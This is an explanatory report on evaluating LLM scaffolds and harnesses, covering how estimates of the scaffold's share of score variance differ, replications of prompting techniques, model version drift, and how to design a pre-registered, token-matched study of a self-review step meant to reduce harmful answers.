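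Companies that make both a model and a harness can train the model inside that harness. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this may explain why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on one benchmark. Tests by Liu and Han offer little support for this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% and 93.4% in the other two harnesses, and that lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the outside ones. However, Liu and Han cite work in which models that outsiders had trained further on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

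Some gains carry over to other models. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortens old tool results as the model's context fills up and steps in when work stalls. With the context limited to 20,480 tokens, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 on 169 coding tasks. Lewis then ran the harness unchanged on three more models, and all three improved. Because the harness was unchanged, these gains can't come from tuning it separately for each model. The tasks were the same 169, so the result doesn't show whether the gain holds on new tasks.

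Whether a gain carries over to other models may depend on what the mechanism repairs. A small context limits every model, so relieving that limit should help most of them, whereas correcting one model's habit of writing very long responses may not help others. Self-review depends on how well a model recognises harm in its own drafts. This ability probably varies a lot between models, so the developer has little reason to assume that the 30-point drop will carry over.

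### Why estimates of the scaffold's share disagree

Researchers' estimates of the scaffold's share of the variation in scores range from almost nothing to more than the model's share. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers chose different things to compare.

Take two models and two scaffolds, with no interaction. If the scaffolds differ by S points and the models by D points, then

scaffold's share = S² / (S² + D²)

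Suppose the better scaffold adds 10 points to either model. If the models are 4 points apart, the scaffold accounts for 100/116, or 86%, of the variance in scores. If the developer replaces the weaker model with one that is 40 points behind the stronger, that share falls to 100/1,700, or 6%, even though the scaffold still adds 10 points.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García and colleagues, resembles the second case. It attributes 1.5% of the explained variance to the scaffold, 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability and 30.1% to the domain and breadth of the task. The study included more than 25,000 runs, but only three models and two scaffolds. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolds were ReAct and a tool-calling loop, two similar versions of the basic agent loop. The 1.5% is good evidence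 that the choice between those two loops mattered little on those scientific tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold that adds a reliable checker or a search tool.

Gundlach and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the leaderboard data. They first predicted each system's accuracy from its benchmark and its price, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. Their scaffolds were far more varied, and in the most extreme case, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

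The analysis also controls for price. More expensive models tend to be more accurate, so this removes part of the difference between models, along with whatever a scaffold gains by using more tokens. The result therefore shows whether the choice of model or scaffold matters more at a given price, not overall. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis can't fully separate a good scaffold from one that happens to suit its benchmark. The group calls the work a first pass and had Claude Opus analyze the data under its guidance.

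*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares two models of similar strength, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by 0 to 8 points and changing the model by 4 to 10, so neither clearly mattered more. With 50 tasks and one run each, most of those differences could be due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold between the harnesses Goose and OpenCode.

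The 40-fold figure may partly reflect differences in how tokens were counted. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks, using about 28,000 tokens per solved task and averaging 18 turns per task, which comes to about 750 tokens per turn. Agents normally reread their instructions and the conversation at every turn. Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone took 7,000 tokens in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose reports only a single total, so it may count reread text differently, and Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes. Liu and Han used one price list per model for all tokens and found that the most expensive harness cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

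The range of scores tends to grow with the number of models or harnesses tested. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with the model fixed and twelve models spanned 16.8 points with the harness fixed. The second range is 3.4 times the first, but after adjusting for the different numbers tested, assuming scores follow a bell curve, models varied about 2.4 times as much as harnesses. A poor connection between a harness and the benchmark can also count as a harness effect. In another study they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

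Finally, researchers have to decide whether the scaffold's share of the variation in scores includes its interaction with the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, includes it. Suppose one scaffold raises model A's score by 20 points and lowers model B's by 20, and the models are equally good on average. The scaffold's average effect is zero, so its share is 0% without the interaction and 100% with it. Gringras, who separates interactions from average effects, found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 3.2 times as much variation as the scaffold's average effect. He warns policymakers that average effects are a poor guide to particular cases.

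None of these shares predicts how a given scaffold will affect a given model. A developer deciding whether to adopt self-review needs to know how many percentage points the rate of harmful answers fell on each model tested.

### Five prompting techniques in 2024

An earlier replication shows that such gains can disappear. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested five published claims about prompts on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand.

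| Technique | What it adds to the question | Result in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | "Let's think step by step" | No average change |
| Expert role | An instruction to answer as an expert | About +1%, not significant |
| Emotional appeal | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | About +1%, not significant |
| User's education | A biography of a very educated or uneducated user | About −1% either way, not significant |
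| Re-reading | The same question again | Significant gains on both Llama 3 models only |

The original study of step-by-step prompting reported an average improvement of about 36% across 17 models. The study of emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from its figures that the average over all its phrases and benchmarks was 2.6%. The 115% figure came from picking the phrases that worked best.

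Re-reading is a typical example of a technique whose effect depends on the base model, and the two models that benefited belong to one family. The original paper also reported a gain on GPT-3.5, which the replication did not find. But the average gain across GPT-3.5 and an older GPT-3 model was only 2.7%. With 750 questions per version and accuracy near 80%, an unpaired test has 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more. The replication is therefore strong evidence against a general gain of 36% but weak evidence against one of 2.7%.

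Vaugrante and colleagues observed that the latest models seemed to reason step by step without being told to, which may partly explain why the instruction didn't help. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't reason step by step on its own, and it gained nothing from the instruction either.

Later tests gave similar results for simple questions but not for agents. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 198 difficult science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than chance would produce. For agents on SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, by up to 15%. The effect of reasoning can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard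 tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds, though with so few tasks, chance may explain much of this.

### When the model changes under the same name

A developer who wants to repeat a test a year later may find that the model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues report that some providers replace the model behind an address without notice, and that services that resell access may supply versions stored at different numerical precision. Vaugrante and colleagues gave the dates of their runs, 6 to 17 June 2024, for this reason. Starace could fix the version of four of his five models, but Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a preview that it could change.

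Open weights solve only part of the problem, because scores also depend on who runs the model. Epoch AI gave the same open models the same questions through different providers and got different scores for every model, with newer models affected most. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. One way of accessing gpt-oss dropped the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels performed the same. A developer who used it to test whether longer reasoning helps gpt-oss could have concluded that it doesn't.

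Replacing a model can reorder the results even when the provider announces the change. DeepSeek replaced its V4-Flash model with V4.1-Flash in 2026, and Liu and Han ran both on the 45 hard tasks. Table cells with two numbers show combinations that they ran twice.

| Tasks solved out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

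OpenCode went from last place with the older model to first with the newer one. The older model's ranking of the harnesses is uncertain because two of them had only one run. But no repeated run on these tasks differed from its original by more than 3 tasks, and OpenCode gained 8. A company that had rejected OpenCode based on the older model's results would have had reason to reconsider a few months later.

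Improvements to a scaffold can also stop mattering once the model is strong enough. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5's scores with a year-old version of Claude Code and with the current version differed by at most one task. They also cite a study of another scaffold, in which 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

The same could happen to self-review. Suppose the developer moves to a newer base model that gives 3 harmful answers to the 20 requests instead of 8. Even a perfect review could prevent only those 3, lowering the rate of harmful answers by 15 percentage points. If training has taught the new model to refuse the 6 requests that the review used to catch, the remaining harmful answers may be ones that the review misses. The developer would then pay for the second call, and the system would still refuse some harmless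 requests, without preventing any harm.

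## How would a sound study be set up?

The developer's test, in which harmful answers fell from 8 to 2, used 20 requests, one run of each, one base model and one comparison. A sound study would use more of all four. The developer would also choose the design before the first run, because afterwards they would know which choices favour self-review.

### The claim and the five arms

The developer first writes a claim that the results could contradict. Here, the claim is that asking the model to review its draft for harm lowers the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points, compared with both a placebo review and extra answers that use as many tokens. The developer also claims that the review raises refusals of harmless requests by less than 5 points. The first threshold is 10 points because the review more than doubles the tokens per request, and the developer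 wouldn't accept that increase for a smaller benefit.

The claim needs five arms.

| Arm | What happens to each request | Average tokens | What comparing it with self-review tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | One answer | 400 | Whether the whole step lowers the rate |
| Safety instruction | One answer, with an added sentence about refusing harmful requests | 450 | Whether a sentence would do as well |
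| Extra answers | Three separate answers, and a refusal if any of them is one | 1,200 | Whether extra computation would do as well |
| Placebo review | A draft, a spelling review, and a rewrite wherever the harm review led to one | 980 | Whether asking about harm matters |
| Self-review | A draft, a harm review, and a rewrite if the review flags the draft | 980 | |

The token counts use the lengths from the earlier example and assume that the review flags 30% of drafts for harmful requests and 5% for harmless ones. On harmful requests, self-review averages 850 + 0.3 × 750 = 1,075 tokens. Under the directional rule, comparing it with all three answers (1,200 tokens) can therefore support a gain, and comparing it with only the first two (800 tokens) can rule one out.

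Four of the arms can share a first draft, which serves as the bare model's answer, the first of the extra answers, and the text examined in both reviews. Sharing it saves about 30% of the tokens and removes some of the random variation between arms. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reused first-round answers, but still counted their tokens for every method that relied on them.

### Prompts and tuning

For the test, the developer draws 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at random from those that users sent to the chatbot in a stated month. Two people who don't know how the review works sort the candidate requests into harmful and harmless, and nobody checks beforehand which ones the base model gets wrong. Some of the harmless requests should look dangerous.

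Another 60 requests form a development set for tuning. The original 20 belong there, since the developer has already seen how both systems answer them. The developer rewrites the instruction and the review question the same number of times, then picks a version of the instruction with which the system refuses about as many harmless requests as it does with self-review. The placebo needs no tuning, because it copies the form of the finished review.

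### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting any data, the developer pre-registers the study, as Gringras did, by recording the plan in a dated document. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for experiments that treat language models as participants in behavioural studies. Most of it also suits a test of a scaffold. The developer would record:

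- the exact version of each model and every prompt, word for word
- the main comparisons and the formula for each
- the judge's model and instructions
- what happens to crashed runs and unreadable reviews
- the number of runs, with no early stopping
- how many prompts and models the developer tried during development, and what those trials showed

To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro simulated *anchoring*, the shift of an estimate towards an irrelevant number. She varied six choices, including the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, to produce 2,430 versions of one experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

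The choice of formula for a fitted curve can alone determine whether a result is significant. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi specified four comparisons in advance, including one between debate and independent answers with the evidence split among the agents. He used a fitted curve to estimate what independent answers would score for the same number of tokens. With the main curve, debate led by 7.3 points (interval 2.4 to 12.2). With the stricter curve that his procedure prescribes for claims of a gain, debate led by 3.5 points (interval −1.3 to 8.2), which is not significant.

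He also used Holm's method to correct for making four comparisons. The method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. The developer's claim about harmful answers needs no such correction, because it requires self-review to beat both the placebo and the extra answers. A correction would be needed if the developer would claim success after beating either one.

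For each request, the formula takes the difference between the two arms' three-run averages. The estimated effect is the average of these differences over the 100 harmful requests. If the true rate in the pool used earlier falls from 40% to 30%, the study has 82% to 94% power to detect the drop on one base model. The power depends on whether self-review helps a little on every request or a lot on a few. The chance that both comparisons succeed is somewhat lower.

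The 100 harmless requests are just enough to test the claim about refusals. If every arm refuses 2% of them, the study has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. If self-review really raises the rate to 6%, the study probably won't settle the question.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a three-stage writing system, also limited what the researchers could do after an unfavourable result. They fixed the test data, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the test data, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as new confirmation.

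### Running, scoring and publishing

The software runs the five arms in random order over the same days, so that any change the provider makes to a model affects all the arms equally. A judge then scores the answers blind, and two people, also blind, read 50 answers from each combination of arm and base model.

The developer publishes the transcripts and a table with one row per run, giving the request, arm, model, tokens and verdicts. If some answers are too dangerous to release, the table can still include their verdicts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reporting card requires an explicit blank for any resource that nobody measured, so that readers don't assume it was equal.

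### What it costs and what to cut first

The full study has 5 arms × 4 base models × 200 prompts × 3 runs = 12,000 runs. Without shared drafts, the runs use about 9.6 million tokens, and a judge that reads every answer uses about 5.4 million more. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the total cost is about $150.

People's time costs far more. Reading 1,000 answers twice, at two minutes per reading, takes 67 hours. Finding and sorting 260 requests, at ten minutes each, takes another 43 hours.

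Agents are much more expensive to run. At $1.84 per attempt, the average for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 12,000 runs would cost about $22,000.

When money is short, the developer can make these cuts in order. Each row includes the cuts above it.

| Cut | Runs left | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One run per prompt instead of three | 4,000 | Precision: power to detect a 10-point drop on one model falls to about 56% |
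| One base model instead of four | 1,000 | Any claim about other models |
| No placebo review | 800 | The claim that asking about harm matters, rather than any second reading |
| No safety instruction | 600 | The claim that the review does better than one added sentence |
| 100 prompts instead of 200 | 300 | Reliable detection of drops smaller than about 20 points |

Runs are the first thing to cut, because having fewer of them weakens every claim a little but removes none. Prompts are the last, because all the remaining comparisons depend on them. The 300-run version still compares self-review with the bare model and with extra answers, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. People can read all 150 answers to the harmful requests, so that part needs no automated judge.

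Any smaller version of the study should keep the harmless prompts, because without them the developer can't tell whether the system simply refuses everything. The full version should use four base models from four different companies, and the developer should report the results for each model separately.

### Reading the pattern across arms

The comparisons are most informative together. This invented table shows the number of harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. All arms use the same base model and refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

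| Bare model | Safety instruction | Extra answers | Placebo review | Self-review | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 27 | 39 | 10 | Asking about harm lowers the rate, and neither extra answers nor the instruction does as well. |
| 40 | 11 | 27 | 39 | 10 | Self-review works, but one sentence does about as well for half the tokens. |
| 40 | 35 | 11 | 39 | 10 | Self-review works, but extra answers may be as good. If the first two alone do as well, they rule out a gain. |
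| 40 | 35 | 27 | 11 | 10 | A second pass lowers the rate, whatever the scaffold asks. |
| 40 | 35 | 27 | 25 | 10 | A second pass and the question about harm each prevent about 15 harmful answers. |
| 40 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 38 | Self-review has no effect large enough to matter on these requests. |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | The model already refuses nearly everything, so the test has no room to show a 10-point drop. |

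Two arms count as "about as good" as each other only if they pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The results may support different conclusions for different base models, in which case the developer can't report just one.

### What 20 prompts and one model can support

The original test still has some value if the developer describes it accurately. The report might read: "We gave 20 harmful requests to one model, once each. It answered 8 harmfully without self-review and 2 with it. We chose the requests ourselves and did not test harmless ones."

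If the developer kept the drafts, the report can also list the answers that the review changed. But it can't show whether a spelling review would have changed them too, or what would happen on other requests.

Such a report can justify the 300-run study, and its prompt-by-prompt table can help researchers plan that study. The report can't support the claim "self-review makes models safer", or even "self-review reduces harmful answers by 75%", because readers will assume both apply to requests that nobody tested.

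### What existing guidance prescribes

No official guidance covers exactly this kind of study. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version yet. The NIST centre responsible is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

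The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that testers consider publishing results for each test item, lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and tells testers to qualify their claims. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example in which an agent may use at most 500,000 weighted tokens, a cap that is weaker than a matched budget.

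In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their own research. The advice to spend money on new prompts first serves a different aim. The Princeton researchers want to know whether an agent behaves the same way every time, which only repetition can show. The developer wants to know how a rate changes over many requests, and new requests usually provide more information about that.

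*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its guidance focuses on what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards, including whether a model refuses, so a study of self-review falls outside its scope but can still use its methods.

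One of the network's rules of thumb would suit the developer badly. The network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 20 requests, the final test would have only 4 to 6. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. An attribution study needs most of its prompts in the final test to detect the small differences between arms.

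Guidance also differs on when to commit to a plan. The network calls pre-registration best practice, and describes it as approving the experiments, and even a draft report, before work on the model starts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, puts pre-registration at the end of the third of six phases, after the goals, design and project plan are set. The sixth phase ends with a report that explains every departure from the plan. The registration can stay private if the content is sensitive.

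PREP-Eval lets testers run pilots after registering, and lets them adjust the analysis after a first look at the data if they document the change. That suits an evaluation meant to explore a system. In the self-review study, though, an analysis chosen after a look at the data should count as exploratory, even if the developer explains it fully. Vaccaro's template is stricter and allows changes between stages only under rules set in advance, such as switching to harder items if a pilot scores above 90%.

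Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six cases. Five are existing studies that they analyzed with the protocol afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the protocol fits many kinds of evaluation, but not that teams who follow it get more reliable results.

### Seeking the best result or a fair contrast

Much official advice concerns *elicitation*, the attempt to find out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that this matters because testers who use a model in its plainest form may underestimate what a skilled criminal could get from it. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

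Many steps in its checklist also belong in a good attribution study. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, keep test data out of development, and report both negative and positive results. The checklist also includes fixing serious failures and trying every prompting technique that might improve performance.

A tester who wants the highest score can give each model its own prompt, add a search tool, raise the token limit and keep whatever works. If the score rises from 40% to 70%, the tester has learned that the model can reach 70% with help, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which change was responsible.

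In an attribution study, every change that isn't part of the mechanism has to be applied to all the arms. If the developer raises the length limit for self-review because answers are being cut off, the limit has to rise for the bare model too. The network also says that scoring should always be the same for every system, but that prompts should stay constant only when the aim is to compare the prompts or settings themselves.

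Some tuning is necessary in both cases, because a badly worded review question may show no effect where a better one would have. The developer can therefore do the elicitation on the development set, freeze the best version of each arm, and then compare them fairly on the 200 test prompts. The attribution study doesn't measure how often determined attackers would get harmful answers past the review, so someone worried about them needs another elicitation study afterwards, in which people try to do this.

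### Does pre-registration slow exploratory work?

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI research venues should require pre-registration, which they did not do at the time. Pre-registration still allows unplanned experiments, which answers the objection that many useful findings come from them. The developer can spend months trying ideas on the development set and has to commit to a plan only before the final test. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result becomes more credible if researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study.

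Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, make a sharper objection. They find it "hard to see what the benefit would be" when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments also make it easy to try hundreds of versions and report one. Rerunning the published version won't reveal the others, even if the code is public. She is right, although a rerun on new prompts would expose many of the false gains.

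A dishonest developer can still run the study first and register it afterwards. Asking for the history of pilot tests makes this riskier but doesn't prevent it. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, because if a reviewer demands even a small change, the finished runs become useless.

The evidence that pre-registration helps comes mostly from other fields. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Registered studies in the social and behavioural sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, though researchers may also choose to register different kinds of studies. One example from tests of scaffolds is Gringras, who corrected several false findings by returning to the judge he had registered.

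### Can small teams afford this?

Many small teams cannot carry out the full design, mainly because it requires so many hours of reading. The international network acknowledges the problem but leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. Carro and colleagues wrote their protocol partly for small and medium-sized teams. They suggest a light first pass through the planning phases, then feedback and a full pass.

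One person could manage the 300-run version for a chatbot. For an agent at $1.84 per attempt, it would cost about $550. The plan can fit on a page, and writing it takes almost no time compared with the month the developer has already spent on the scaffold.

Some agent tasks cost far more per run, and a small team may be able to afford only 20 runs. The team can still publish every result in full so that others can add their own runs, but it can't claim more than its 20 runs support.
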